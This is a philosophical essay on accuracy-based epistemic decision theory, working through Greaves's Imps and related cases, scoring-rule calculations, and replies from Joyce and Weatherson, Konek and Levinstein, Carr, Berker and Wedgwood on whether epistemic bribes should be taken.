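*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)²

She can't change the first term on the right. The second is zero if she announces *p* and positive otherwise, so the best score she can expect is *p*(1 − *p*).

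If the rule used the plain distance from the truth instead of its square, it would reward her for exaggerating. Her expected distance from the truth would be 0.42 if she announced 0.7, but 0.30 if she announced 1. Philosophers call a rule "proper" if anyone with coherent credences expects her own credences to be the most accurate. The quadratic rule is proper, and so is a logarithmic one.

The same reasoning applies to credences that nobody announces. A woman who is 70% confident of rain expects that credence to be more accurate than any other she could have. Her interest in accuracy gives her no reason to change it until she gets new evidence.

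Accuracy also seems to explain why credences should be coherent. However a coin lands, a man with credence 0.6 in heads and 0.6 in tails will have an inaccuracy score of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, whereas credence 0.5 in each would give him 0.50. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* describes arguments of this form, which treat credences as irrational if some alternative would have been better whatever the world is like. In 1998 James Joyce, the philosopher who invented Rachel, proved that every incoherent set of credences has such an alternative on a range of accuracy measures.

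### Beliefs that affect their own accuracy

The forecaster's announcement doesn't affect the weather, so *p* stays the same whichever *x* she picks. But some beliefs affect how likely they are to be true. In *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, Carr describes an actor in a television comedy who auditions for the role of a frightened prison inmate. He will look frightened enough only if he expects to fail, so his pessimism makes him more likely to get the part. A trendsetter may also make something cool by believing that it is.

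In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves set out five cases to test what the pursuit of accuracy recommends when beliefs and facts are linked in this way. In each of them the agent has some credence *x* in a proposition:

| Case | The agent's proposition | What goes with a credence of *x* | Nature of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Alice will get a promotion | A chance of 1 − *x* that she gets it | Her insecure boss prefers people who lack confidence |
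| Leap | Bob will clear a chasm if he jumps | A chance of *x* that he clears it | Confidence helps him jump |
| Embezzlement | Charlie's colleague is guilty | A chance of *x* that he has scrambled some files | He predicted her belief |
| Arrogance | Dean is arrogant | A probability of 1 − *x* that he is | Arrogant people tend not to think they are |
| Imps | There is a child in front of Emily | A chance of 1 − *x*/2 that each of several other children comes out to play | The children read her mind |

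Writers on these cases talk about "choosing" a credence, although people can't usually believe things at will. Carr points out that this needn't matter, because the theory can be used to assess people's beliefs from the outside without assuming that they have any control over them.

### Evidential and causal epistemic decision theory

If we put accuracy in the place of money, we can apply the familiar theories of choice to beliefs. Write I(*c*, *w*) for the inaccuracy of a set of credences *c* in a possible world *w*. There are three ways to calculate how inaccurate an agent should expect *c* to be:

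Unconditional: Σ P(*w*) × I(*c*, *w*)

Evidential: Σ P(*w* | *c*) × I(*c*, *w*)

Causal: Σ P(K) × I(*c*, K)

P stands for the agent's credences before she chooses, and each theory recommends the *c* with the lowest total.

The forecaster used the unconditional formula, which also underlies the usual accuracy arguments. The weight it gives each world doesn't depend on which credences she adopts. Konek and Levinstein remark in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* that the corresponding theory of action comes with a tacit warning to use it only when acts don't affect the probabilities. The lazy student ignored this warning in deciding not to study.

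Evidential epistemic decision theory weights each world by its probability given that the agent has the credences being evaluated. Causal epistemic decision theory uses Lewis's dependency hypotheses, with sets of credences in place of acts. All three formulas give the same answer when the facts and the agent's beliefs are independent.

In Promotion, Alice's credence *x* gives her a chance of 1 − *x* of getting the job. Her expected inaccuracy is

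(1 − *x*)(1 − *x*)² + *x* × *x*² = (1 − *x*)³ + *x*³

This is 1 if she is certain that she will get the promotion or certain that she won't, because she is then guaranteed to be wrong. It is 0.37 at a credence of 0.3 and reaches its minimum of 0.25 at 0.5. Both the evidential and the causal theory recommend 0.5, which is also the only credence that equals the chance it produces. Under the unconditional formula, if Alice starts with credence 0.3, she should keep it, even though having it makes her 70% likely to get the promotion.

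Bob's situation is the reverse. His expected inaccuracy is

*x*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *x*)*x*² = *x*(1 − *x*)

This is zero at both ends and highest in the middle. If he is certain that he will clear the chasm he will clear it, and if he is certain that he won't, then he won't. Both theories tell him to be certain and are indifferent about which way, much as the agent with the diamond box could hold either belief without being wrong. (Bob has an obvious practical preference, but the theories consider only accuracy.)

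Carr uses an almost identical case about a yoga student's handstand to show how the causal theory reaches its verdict. Suppose Bob's only options are credences of 0, 0.5 and 1. He knows what would happen at 0 and at 1, but not whether he would succeed at 0.5. A credence of 0.5 has an inaccuracy score of 0.25 whether or not he would succeed. Certainty scores zero in both cases, so it dominates.

Greaves considered this the right verdict about Bob. Carr disagrees, since learning that his chance of success will match his confidence doesn't favour either outcome. The case also causes a technical problem for the causal theory, which never lets a credence strictly between 0 and 1 recommend itself here, whatever measure of accuracy we use. No measure therefore remains proper in the causal sense. The evidential version has the same difficulty as EDT had with a player who already knew what she would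 do. If an agent is certain which credences she has, the expected accuracy of every alternative is undefined. Carr notes that propriety then holds only trivially, because there is nothing to compare.

### Embezzlement and Newcomb's problem

Charlie has conclusive evidence that her colleague embezzled money. He is very good at predicting what she believes, and he had an opportunity to tamper with some files before she read them. If he expected her to have credence *x* in his guilt, there is a chance of *x* that he tampered with them. He would have done this by starting a process that tossed a fair coin for each statement in the files and replaced the statement with its negation if the coin landed heads.

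The files were accurate to begin with. If he left them alone, everything she read is true. If he scrambled them, each statement she read has a 50% chance of being true. Suppose there are ten statements. Her expected inaccuracy is:

| What Charlie believes | Files left alone | Files scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| He is innocent, and every statement is true | 1 | 6 |
| He is guilty, and every statement is true | 0 | 5 |
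| He is guilty, with credence 0.5 in each statement | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the first two rows, believing in his guilt improves her score by exactly 1 in either column, just as the transparent box adds $1,000 whatever the other one contains. But the colleague will almost always have left the files alone for someone who goes on to believe in his innocence, and scrambled them for someone who believes in his guilt. People who deny his obvious guilt therefore tend to score about 1, while those who accept it score about 2.5, even if they sensibly stop trusting the files.

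If the colleague can tell these two kinds of person apart with 99% accuracy, the expected scores are about 1.05 and 2.50. On the evidential theory, Charlie should compare these scores and have credence 0 in something she has conclusive evidence for. A follower of the causal theory treats the state of the files as fixed and believes in his guilt. Like a two-boxer, she can say that the other choice would have left her worse off, in her case by one more mistake.

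The case depends on the colleague *predicting* her belief. If he instead read her opinion from a brain scan after she had formed it, and only then decided whether to scramble the files, her belief would cause the damage. The causal theory would then recommend denial, as the evidential theory already does.

### Working through Imps

Greaves's last case is the only one in which the belief causes the reward. Emily is walking in a garden and sees a child playing in front of her. In a summerhouse nearby are *n* more children, who can read her mind and may come out in a minute. If she is certain that there is a child in front of her, each of them comes out with probability 1/2, and if she is certain that there isn't, they all come out. In general, if her credence that there is a child in front of her is *x*, each of the others comes out with probability 1 − *x*/2.

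Emily needs a credence *x* that there is a child in front of her, and a credence for each of the other children that they will come out. She can see that the first child is there, and because this is true, her inaccuracy about it is (1 − *x*)².

Once she has settled on *x*, the best credence for each of the others is the chance that it comes out, as with the forecaster. A credence that equals a chance *p* has an expected inaccuracy of *p*(1 − *p*), and here *p* is 1 − *x*/2. So she can expect an inaccuracy of (*x*/2)(1 − *x*/2) for each child in the summerhouse, and her total is

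(1 − *x*)² + *n*(*x*/2)(1 − *x*/2)

The slope of this expression shows whether a little more confidence in the visible child would raise or lower her inaccuracy. Differentiating with respect to *x* gives

−2(1 − *x*) + (*n*/2)(1 − *x*) = (1 − *x*)(*n*/2 − 2)

The factor 1 − *x* is positive for every credence below 1, so the sign of the slope depends only on the number of children, *n*. If *n* is less than four, her inaccuracy falls as *x* rises from 0 to 1, so she does best by fully believing what she sees. If *n* is more than four, her inaccuracy rises with *x*, so she does best by completely denying what she sees. If *n* is exactly four, every credence gives the same inaccuracy.

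| Credence in the visible child | Two others | Four others | Ten others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honesty) | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 1 | 2.125 |
| 0 (denial) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If Emily is certain that the visible child is there, she is right about that child but has credence 0.5 in each of the others, which adds a penalty of 0.25 per child. If she is certain that the visible child is not there, she receives the maximum penalty of 1 for that mistake and none for the others. Denial therefore gives her a lower total penalty when there are more than four other children.

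With ten children in the summerhouse, then, Emily scores exactly 2.5 if she is honest and exactly 1 if she denies what she sees. She knows both scores in advance. If she is honest, her credence of 0.5 for each child scores 0.25 whether or not that child comes out.

Most people think Emily would be irrational to deny that there is a child in front of her. Her evidence for the child is as good as evidence gets, and denying it would still be a mistake even though it is useful. But accuracy is her only goal, and her beliefs will be more accurate overall if she makes this mistake.

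Konek and Levinstein observe that whether accepting this particular bribe improves overall accuracy depends on how we measure accuracy, but that for any measure, some version of the case contains a bribe that does. On the logarithmic rule, for example, the inaccuracy of a credence *x* in a true proposition is −ln *x*, which has no upper limit as *x* approaches zero. Complete denial of what Emily sees would therefore be infinitely inaccurate, and no gain in accuracy about the other children could offset that. But she can still gain by denying it *almost* completely. With ten other children, fully believing what she sees gives a total inaccuracy of 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9. A credence of 0.06 in the visible child gives about 2.8 for that child and 1.3 for the others together, a total of about 4.2. So under the logarithmic measure Emily no longer gains by being certain of a falsehood, as she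 does under the quadratic one, but she still gains by being 94% confident of it.

### Why the causal theory doesn't help Emily

The formula for Imps also gives Charlie's expected inaccuracy in Embezzlement if her colleague is a perfect predictor. When he expects her credence in his guilt to be *x*, each statement in the files has a 1 − *x*/2 chance of being true, which is also the chance that a child comes out in Imps. On the evidential theory, Emily and Charlie should therefore both deny a known fact if more than four other propositions are at stake.

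A causal theorist can distinguish Charlie's case from Emily's. Charlie's belief doesn't affect the files, so it can't improve her accuracy about their contents. The causal theory therefore ignores the predicted reward, for the same reason that it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Emily's belief does affect the children. If she denied what she sees, they would all come out because of her denial, and the causal theory has to count this in favour of denial.

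Bribes pose no problem for practical decision theory. If someone offers $1,000 for an act that costs $1, the act is worth doing, and nobody faults CDT for recommending it. Emily's bribe is strange only because she gives up accuracy to gain accuracy. A theory that evaluates acts by their effects will recommend any act that gains her more of what she values than it loses, so no refinement to how the theory handles evidence about those effects will change its verdict on Emily.

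### The unstable verdict in Arrogance

Such refinements do help Dean, who is wondering whether he is arrogant. He thinks that people are likely to be arrogant if they have a low credence that they are, and unlikely to be if they have a high one. If he ends up with credence *x* that he is arrogant, he thinks the probability that he is arrogant is 1 − *x*. Alice's credence and her chance of promotion were related in the same way, but her confidence affects her boss, while Dean's opinion of himself is only a sign of what he is like.

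The evidential theory ignores this difference, and tells Dean to have credence 0.5 for the same reason it told Alice to. The causal theory treats his arrogance as something his opinion can't change. If he currently has credence 0.3 in it, the expected inaccuracy of adopting *x* is

0.3(1 − *x*)² + 0.7*x*²

which is lowest at 0.3. So he should settle on 0.3. But once he has settled on 0.3, he has learned something about himself. People with that opinion are 70% likely to be arrogant, so he moves to 0.7. The theory now recommends 0.7, and settling on that is evidence that he is only 30% likely to be arrogant. He can go back and forth like this for ever.

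The philosopher Andy Egan has a practical case with the same structure. Paul can press a button that kills every psychopath. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but not enough to die for it. He thinks only a psychopath would press the button. If he is confident that he isn't one, CDT recommends pressing. Once he decides to press, he has strong evidence that doing so would kill him, so CDT then recommends not pressing.

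A variant called deliberational causal decision theory deals with this by requiring a stable choice, one that still looks best once the agent takes into account that she is choosing it. For Dean, this means that *x* must equal 1 − *x*, so the only acceptable credence is 0.5. He can reach it by revising his credence gradually. If he starts at 0.3 and each time moves a quarter of the way to the credence that the evidence then supports, he goes to 0.4, then 0.45, then 0.475, and can get as close to 0.5 as he likes.

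It is less clear that a thoughtful Dean should accept the statistics. They may hold for people who have never considered the connection between arrogance and self-image, but be weak evidence about someone who arrived at 0.5 by solving an equation. Demski raised a similar worry about the smoking lesion. The case still tests the theories if we stipulate, as Greaves does, that Dean takes his final opinion to be evidence of this kind.

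Charlie's case also needs the deliberational variant. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 50% chance that her colleague scrambled the files. She then has credence 0.75 in each statement, and under the ordinary causal theory she should keep that credence while believing he is guilty. But she knows that she believes he is guilty and that he predicts her beliefs well. She should therefore conclude that he has almost certainly scrambled the files and lower her credence in each statement to about 0.5, as the deliberational theory requires. Under that theory, she should believe what her evidence supports and accept that she will know very little about what was in the files.

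The table gives the verdicts for ten file statements and ten summerhouse children, with a perfect predictor in Embezzlement:

| Case | Evidential | Causal | Deliberational causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leap | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Embezzlement | 0 in his guilt, 1 in each statement | 1 in his guilt, no change to the statements | 1 in his guilt, 0.5 in each statement |
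| Arrogance | 0.5 | Whatever he starts with | 0.5 |
| Imps | 0 in the visible child, 1 in each of the others | 0 in the visible child, 1 in each of the others | 0 in the visible child, 1 in each of the others |

Greaves concluded that a variant of the causal theory deals well with most cases, but that no epistemic decision theory seems to match our judgements about cases like Imps. Requiring stability doesn't help there, because Emily's denial is already stable. Once she has decided on it and taken that decision into account, she is sure that the other children will come out, but she knows that if she changed her mind about the visible child, each of them would have only a 50% chance of coming out. Changing her mind would still raise her inaccuracy from 1 to 2.5.

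One might go back to the unconditional formula, which ignores the effects of Emily's beliefs. If she is certain of the visible child and has credence 0.5 that each of the ten others will come out, her expected inaccuracy under this formula is 2.5 if she keeps those credences and 6 if she switches to denial, so by this standard she should keep believing that the visible child is there. However, the formula doesn't determine what she should believe about the children in the summerhouse. If she began certain that all ten would come out, she could keep that belief too, and she would expect a perfect score even though each child had only an even chance of appearing. The formula rules out the bribe because it ignores how denial would affect the children, and it allowed Alice to keep her credence of 0.3 because it likewise ignored the effects of her belief.

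Greaves took the Imps case as support for the view that the intuitive notion of rational belief doesn't fit any theory on which we should believe whatever has the best results for accuracy. Konek and Levinstein try to save such a theory by judging the state of having a belief separately from the act of adopting it.

### Incoherent credences that score better

Emily's best credences, 0 in one proposition and 1 in ten others, go against her evidence but are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Michael Caie, also writing in 2013, argued that pursuing accuracy can require people to break those laws too.

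His argument concerns sentences about one's own credences. Let S be the sentence "My credence in S is below one half". S is true if the speaker's credence in it is below one half and false otherwise, so it is related to the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". Ordinary events can have the same structure. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) adapts Greaves's Promotion so that Alice's boss will promote her if and only if her credence that she'll get the promotion is below one half.

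Suppose that Alice knows this and wants accurate credences both in the proposition that she will get the promotion and in its negation. Coherence requires the two credences to add up to 1. Her scores under the quadratic rule are:

| Credence that she gets it | Credence that she doesn't | Does she get it? | Inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Yes | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | No | 0.98 |
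| 0.49 | 0 | Yes | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No | 0.25 |

No coherent pair gets a better (lower) score than 0.50. If her credence *x* in the promotion is at least one half, she doesn't get it and a coherent pair scores 2*x*², which reaches its minimum of 0.50 when *x* = 0.5. If *x* is below one half, she gets it and the score is 2(1 − *x*)², which is always above 0.50.

Credences of 0.5 in the promotion and 1 in its negation are incoherent, because they add up to 1.5, but their inaccuracy score is only 0.25, the lowest she can get. A credence of 0.5 in the promotion is the lowest that makes the boss refuse it, so it is the closest to the truth of all the credences that lead him to refuse. Her credence in the negation doesn't affect his decision, so she can set it to 1 and be exactly right.

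This looks impossible after Joyce's theorem, according to which every incoherent pair has a coherent rival that is more accurate whatever happens. There is indeed such a rival, with credences of 0.25 and 0.75:

| Alice's credences | Inaccuracy if she gets the promotion | Inaccuracy if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.125 |

The second row is better in both columns, but Alice can't change rows without also changing columns. With credences of 0.5 and 1, she doesn't get the promotion and scores 0.25. If she switched to 0.25 and 0.75, she would get it and have a worse score, 1.125. Carr explains that Joyce's kind of dominance compares credences even in worlds where the agent doesn't have them. Ordinary dominance, the kind used for acts, compares only what would happen if she adopted each set.

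Caie proposes that an agent should judge a set of credences only by how inaccurate it would be in the world that would be actual if she had it. On this view, a rational person should sometimes have incoherent credences.

The best pair of credences depends on how we set up the case. Carr considers a version of the handstand in which the student succeeds if and only if her credence in success is at most one half. The only change from Alice's case is that the student now succeeds if her credence is exactly 0.5. The best credences are then 0.5 in success and 0 in failure. They again score 0.25, but add up to 0.5 instead of 1.5.

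Alice can't keep coherent credences once she knows what they are. If she notices that she has credence 0.5 in the promotion, she can infer that she won't get it, so she lowers her credence. Once it is below 0.5, she can infer that she will get it, so she raises it again. Dean had a stable point at 0.5, but here the truth changes abruptly at that value, and no credence equals the chance it produces. The incoherent pair is also hard to keep, because if Alice is certain that she won't get the promotion, she has every reason to lower her credence of 0.5 that she will. She can keep it only by not acting on what she knows. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues for suspending judgement in this kind of case.

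Alice will also lose money if she bets on her credences against someone who knows how her boss thinks. Suppose she will buy or sell a $1 bet on her promotion at a price equal to her credence in it. If that credence is 0.5 or more, the bookmaker sells her the bet, she doesn't get the promotion, and she loses at least 50 cents. If it is lower, he buys the bet from her for less than 50 cents, she gets the promotion, and she pays out a dollar. Campbell-Moore shows that with sentences like S, a bookmaker can exploit *any* set of credences, even coherent ones, which are supposed to protect people from guaranteed losses. Alice's smallest possible loss on this bet is 50 cents, which she gets with a credence of exactly 0.5.

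Campbell-Moore also finds that Caie's standard sometimes requires credences below zero. It can require an agent to be wrong about her own credences, or to give different credences to two logically equivalent sentences, and its verdicts depend on which measure of inaccuracy we choose. Campbell-Moore considers these results reasons to reject the standard.

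## Judging whether an epistemic bribe should be taken

With ten children in the summerhouse, Emily scores 1 if she denies that the child she can see is there and 2.5 if she doesn't, and lower is better. Anyone who thinks denial would still be irrational has to explain what is wrong with that comparison. They might say that the scoring leaves something out, that it shows denial is useful but not that it is rational, that a belief about one child deserves no credit for its effect on her beliefs about the others, or that the rationality of a belief never depended on accuracy. Philosophers have defended all of these answers, though a few think Emily should take the bribe.

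### Counting every combination

Joyce and Weatherson (2019) argue in *Accuracy and the Imps* that the scoring left out nearly all of Emily's credences. It covered only eleven propositions, one for each child, but if she is coherent, her credences in those eleven also commit her to credences in their combinations. If Emily is certain that there is no child in front of her, she must also give credence 0 to "there is a child in front of me and the first summerhouse child will come out".

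Taking the bribe makes some of these further credences more accurate and others less accurate. An honest Emily has credence 0.25 that the first two summerhouse children will both come out, which matches the chance. If she takes the bribe, she is certain that they will, and she is right. But an honest Emily also has credence 0.5 that the visible child and the first summerhouse child are either both there or both absent. If she takes the bribe, her credence in this proposition is 0, although it is true.

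Joyce and Weatherson take every proposition about the children into account by listing the possible states of the garden. Each of the eleven children is either there or not, so there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 states. Every proposition is true in some of these states and false in the rest, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁸ propositions. Under the quadratic rule, credences that are more accurate over the states are also more accurate over all the propositions, so it is enough to score the states.

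An honest Emily gives credence 0 to the 1,024 states without the visible child, and is right about all of them. She gives 1/1,024 to each of the others. One of those is the true state, where she is off by 1,023/1,024, and she is off by 1/1,024 on each of the remaining 1,023. Her total inaccuracy is

(1,023² + 1,023)/1,024² = 1,023/1,024, or about 0.999

If she takes the bribe, she is certain that the visible child is absent and the other ten come out. That state is false, which adds 1 to her inaccuracy. She gives credence 0 to the true state, in which all eleven children are present, and this adds another 1. Her total is 2, so the bribe slightly more than doubles her inaccuracy.

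More children in the summerhouse wouldn't change this, because complete honesty scores just under 1 and complete denial scores 2 however many there are. Complete denial is as inaccurate as coherent credences can be, because it makes her completely wrong about half of all the propositions.

Joyce and Weatherson give an everyday reason for counting combinations of propositions. Two forecasters, Ankita and Bojan, each announce a chance of rain for every day of the week. Ankita is sure that one storm is coming, with a 75% chance of arriving on Wednesday and 25% on Thursday. Bojan says 0% for every day. The storm comes on Thursday. Bojan does better when the forecasts are scored day by day, where lower is better, because he scores 1 and Ankita scores 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125. But she was right that there would be a storm and he was wrong. If we also score the proposition that it will rain on one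 of those two days, his total rises to 2 and hers stays the same.

### What the theorem covers

They also prove a general result that doesn't rely on the quadratic rule. Suppose someone is certain of a truth and gives at least some credence to the state that is actual. A bribe would make her certain of one particular state in which that truth is false. The bribe then makes her less accurate under any proper scoring rule that averages over all the propositions and meets three conditions:

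- Inaccuracy falls as credence in a truth rises, and rises as credence in a falsehood rises.
- The score for a proposition depends only on its truth value and the credence in it, not on what it is about.
- A proposition and its negation get the same score.

Joyce and Weatherson say that this isn't a general defence against bribes. It doesn't cover a bribe that asks Emily only to halve a credence of 1/2. It also fails in the case of a woman who has credence 0.9 in one proposition and 0.5 in another, and knows that these are the chances. If she raises the first credence to 0.91, the second proposition is certain to be true. Her expected inaccuracy about the two falls from 0.34 to about 0.09, and counting combinations doesn't reverse the result.

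There is a similar gap in Emily's own case. The theorem is about complete denial, but she could also doubt the visible child without denying it completely. If her credence in that child falls short of certainty by *d*, her expected inaccuracy over the 2,048 states is

1 − (1 + *d*²)¹⁰(1 − 2*d*²)/1,024

| Credence in the visible child | Credence in each of the others | Expected inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
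| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9990 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.9981 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9941 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0385 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |

She does best with a credence of about 0.4 that the child she can see is there. This gains her only half of one per cent over honesty, but if she ought to have the most accurate credences available, she ought to accept the bribe. The same is true whenever there are more than two children in the summerhouse. Counting combinations therefore removes the large reward for completely denying that the child is there, but still slightly rewards serious doubt.

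One can also question whether Emily has all these credences, since nobody has opinions about 2²⁰⁴⁸ propositions, a number with more than 600 digits. Wedgwood, in *Epistemic Teleology*, allows that a person may have attitudes to A and to B but none to "A or B". He also thinks that some propositions may be more important than others, which conflicts with the second condition of the theorem. Joyce and Weatherson would reply that Emily is committed to the extra credences whether or not she has thought about them, and that only practical reasons could justify ignoring the ones that are hard to state. That seems right for a perfectly coherent agent, but less clearly so for a person.

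### Calling the act useful and the state irrational

Joyce and Weatherson defend the goal of being accurate right now, and distinguish credences that *are* accurate from credences that *cause* accuracy. Konek and Levinstein base their whole answer on a similar distinction, and their answer doesn't depend on how many propositions we count.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and he buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, and it would be silly to correct the list. If the detective writes "butter" when he has bought margarine, the mistake is in her record. Philosophers say that desires and beliefs have different *directions of fit*. We act to make the world fit our desires, but our beliefs are supposed to fit the world.

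Konek and Levinstein separate the act of adopting a belief from the state of having it. On their account, an act is good if it has good effects, and adopting a belief is an act. If accuracy is all Emily cares about, denying that the child is there is the best thing she can do. But they judge the state she ends up in only by how well it fits the garden as it then is. They consider someone epistemically irrational if she prefers some other belief state to her own, or should prefer it given her evidence.

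| | Her own state | A rival state, with the children behaving as they do |
|---|---|---|
| Emily is honest | 2.5 | Certain that only the visible child is absent: 6 on average |
| Emily denies the child | 1 | Certain that all eleven are there: 0 |

An honest Emily has no reason to think a different belief state would describe the garden more accurately, but an Emily who has taken the bribe does, because she has evidence that all eleven children are outside. She can't switch to the more accurate state, since the other children would no longer be sure to come out if she believed in the child she can see. Konek and Levinstein don't think this matters, because they aren't advising her on what to do.

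This argument needs an extra step, because if Emily has really become certain that there is no child in front of her, she will also be certain that her beliefs are perfectly accurate. Konek and Levinstein add a principle that someone who knows the objective chances should use them to estimate accuracy, even when her own credences differ. They admit that it fails in some cases, such as a bribe for having false beliefs about the chances themselves. The principle also shows that Emily's state is irrational because she has disregarded conclusive evidence of a child, which can be recognised without using scoring rules.

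The account gives sensible verdicts in other cases. Bob, whose chance of clearing the chasm equals his confidence, may have any credence he likes. Alice should have credence 0.5 if her chance of promotion is one minus her credence. But if her boss instead promotes her only when her credence is below one half, every credence she could have is irrational. Konek and Levinstein accept this, and compare her to a woman choosing between two buttons, where sensors detect which one she prefers and make the other pay more. They blame the world for both predicaments. Wedgwood avoids the dilemma by denying that anyone could rationally believe that her chance depends on her present credence in this way. He thinks that if a perfectly reliable teacher told her so, she should doubt the teacher.

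### Does this still count as pursuing accuracy?

Konek and Levinstein wanted to explain the rules of rational belief as good means to accuracy. Their account seems to undermine this, since an honest Emily knowingly passes up a better score. They answer with an example about choosing a birthday present. You could buy your partner socks and slip her a pill that makes her want socks. The gift would match her desires very well, but in the wrong way. Paying attention to what she already wants is a good method, even though it will sometimes produce a worse match.

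Marxen, in *Epistemic Utility Theory’s Difficult Future*, replies with the example of a car trader choosing between two cars. Both have the same market value today, but the trader knows that one will be worth more than the other if he buys it. A car's value doesn't come from how it got its price, but he should still take the price change into account when deciding which to buy. Similarly, even if a belief gets no credit for making itself true, it doesn't follow that someone pursuing accuracy should ignore that effect.

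Konek and Levinstein can say that the trader is choosing an act, and that they too judge acts by their effects. But they would then be conceding Marxen's main point. Someone who was really trying to acquire accurate beliefs would take the bribe, so the standard by which she is wrong to take it can't just be a method for acquiring them.

James Joyce condemns Emily's denial on other grounds, which Marxen explains using a version with five summerhouse children. The inaccuracy scores are then 1.25 for honesty and 1 for denial. Joyce thinks a more accurate state can make honesty irrational only if it would still look best to someone who had adopted it. Denial fails this test, because once Emily has adopted it and all the children are outside, she would score 0 by being certain that all six are there. Joyce's test holds the children's behaviour fixed, unlike the stability test that denial passed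 under deliberational causal decision theory. He argues that credences are tools for betting and making decisions, and Emily could hardly rely on her denial when deciding whether to kick a football hard across the lawn.

### Carr gives up the aim of accuracy

Carr prefers the unconditional formula, which ignores the effects of adopting a belief. Konek and Levinstein also use this formula in ordinary cases. But Carr denies that it measures how accurate anyone's beliefs can be expected to be, and so calls it "nonconsequentialist expected accuracy".

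Carr's argument uses the yoga student whose chance of doing a handstand equals her confidence that she will. If the student's credence is 0.5, the unconditional formula gives certainty of success an expected inaccuracy of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is worse than the 0.25 for staying at 0.5. Yet she knows that if she were certain, she would succeed and her inaccuracy would be 0. The expected value of a quantity should equal its actual value when that value is known, so the formula can't be giving the expected inaccuracy of a belief she might have. Carr concludes that it evaluates credences as abstract mathematical objects, including in worlds where nobody has them.

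She thinks we should use it anyway, because rational belief follows the evidence, and the handstand case shows that following the evidence can conflict with seeking accuracy. It would be strange if the student's evidence supported both complete confidence in success and complete confidence in failure, but nothing in between.

Carr also uses the handstand case to answer Caie's argument for incoherent credences. Every option looks bad in Caie's examples, so our intuitions about them don't clearly favour either side. But in the handstand case, a credence of 0.5 is coherent and stable, and nothing about it seems irrational. A rule that forbids this credence because certainty would be more accurate is therefore a bad rule. Caie's argument depends on that rule, so Carr rejects the argument.

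She also thinks the handstand example is a problem for anyone who separates acts from states. In Caie's examples, a defender of coherence can say that adopting the incoherent credences is a good act that leads to a bad state. But a student who becomes certain of success is in a coherent state. The only thing wrong is that she became certain without evidence, which is a criticism of the act that the pursuit of accuracy recommends.

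Carr discusses the problems with her own position at length. The unconditional formula sometimes favours being wrong or uncertain about one's own beliefs, even when being right about them would have no downside. If the formula doesn't describe the pursuit of accuracy, we also need some other reason to follow it, and Carr doesn't give one. Her view therefore rules out the bribe without explaining why Emily should refuse it.

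Wedgwood's theory fills part of this gap. He holds that a rational person's credences match the probabilities that her evidence supports, and he counts facts about her own present beliefs as part of that evidence. If Emily is honest, her evidence supports a probability of 1 for the visible child and 0.5 for each of the others, and her credences match. If she denies the child, her evidence supports a probability of 1 for all eleven, and her credence in the visible child doesn't match. This also settles what she should believe about the summerhouse, which the unconditional formula left open. These verdicts come from his account of what the evidence supports and, as Wedgwood acknowledges, not from the idea of minimising inaccuracy.

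### May one belief pay for another?

Unlike the work discussed so far, *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* (Berker, 2013) questions adding up the scores of different beliefs. Berker compares this to ethical theories that let us sacrifice one person whenever others gain enough. He holds that whether a belief is justified never depends on how it affects, directly or indirectly, the truth of beliefs in *other* propositions. Emily's denial is false and against her evidence, and on this view no number of accurate beliefs about other children can make up for that.

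Joyce and Weatherson answer with their two forecasters. Bojan now has credence 0.4 that it will rain next week and 0.4 that it won't, because he thinks patchy evidence justifies little confidence either way. Ankita advises him to raise both to 0.5. Like the man with credence 0.6 in both heads and tails, he would improve his total score by moving to 0.5, whatever happened. But one of the two credences would get worse. If it rains, for example, his credence in a dry week will have moved from 0.4 to 0.5 when it should have been 0. If Berker is right, Bojan can refuse to make one belief worse for the sake of the total. Joyce and Weatherson think Ankita's advice is plainly good, so they reject Berker's principle. They add that it makes no difference whether Bojan can tell which credence will get worse. In ethics, too, if it is wrong to harm a known person for the greater good, it is wrong to harm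 whoever happens to fit some description.

Berker could accept the advice for a reason other than Bojan's total score. In another paper from 2013, he mentions fitting one's beliefs together into a coherent whole as part of what makes a thinker virtuous, so he could tell Bojan to be coherent because coherence is a virtue. The forecasters' case therefore doesn't refute Berker, but anyone who accepts his principle must give up the best-known argument from accuracy to coherence and find another.

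Wedgwood thinks a ban on all trade-offs would be too extreme even in ethics. Hardly anybody would object if one fabulously rich person lost a little so that nine wretched people gained a great deal. He suspects that trading beliefs sounds bad because we can normally keep the true belief and acquire the others as well. That explains many cases well, but Emily can't do both, and her denial still seems irrational. Sharadin, in *Epistemic Consequentialism*, argues that the separateness of propositions doesn't support a ban on trade-offs if we model it on the separateness of persons, and that the phrase has no clear meaning if we don't. Andow (2023), in *Epistemic deontology, epistemic trade-offs, and Kant’s formula of humanity*, argues that a theory of belief based instead on Kant's ethics can forbid the objectionable trade-offs without being ad hoc.

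### The belief-downloader

Some exchanges of beliefs do seem acceptable. The philosopher David Christensen imagined meeting a fish expert at a party while carrying a device that scans both their brains, finds a claim about fish on which they disagree, and replaces his belief with the expert's. He thought it would be rational to switch the device on. Schwarz, in *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes* (2022), asks why Christensen may trade his beliefs for more accurate ones when Emily may not.

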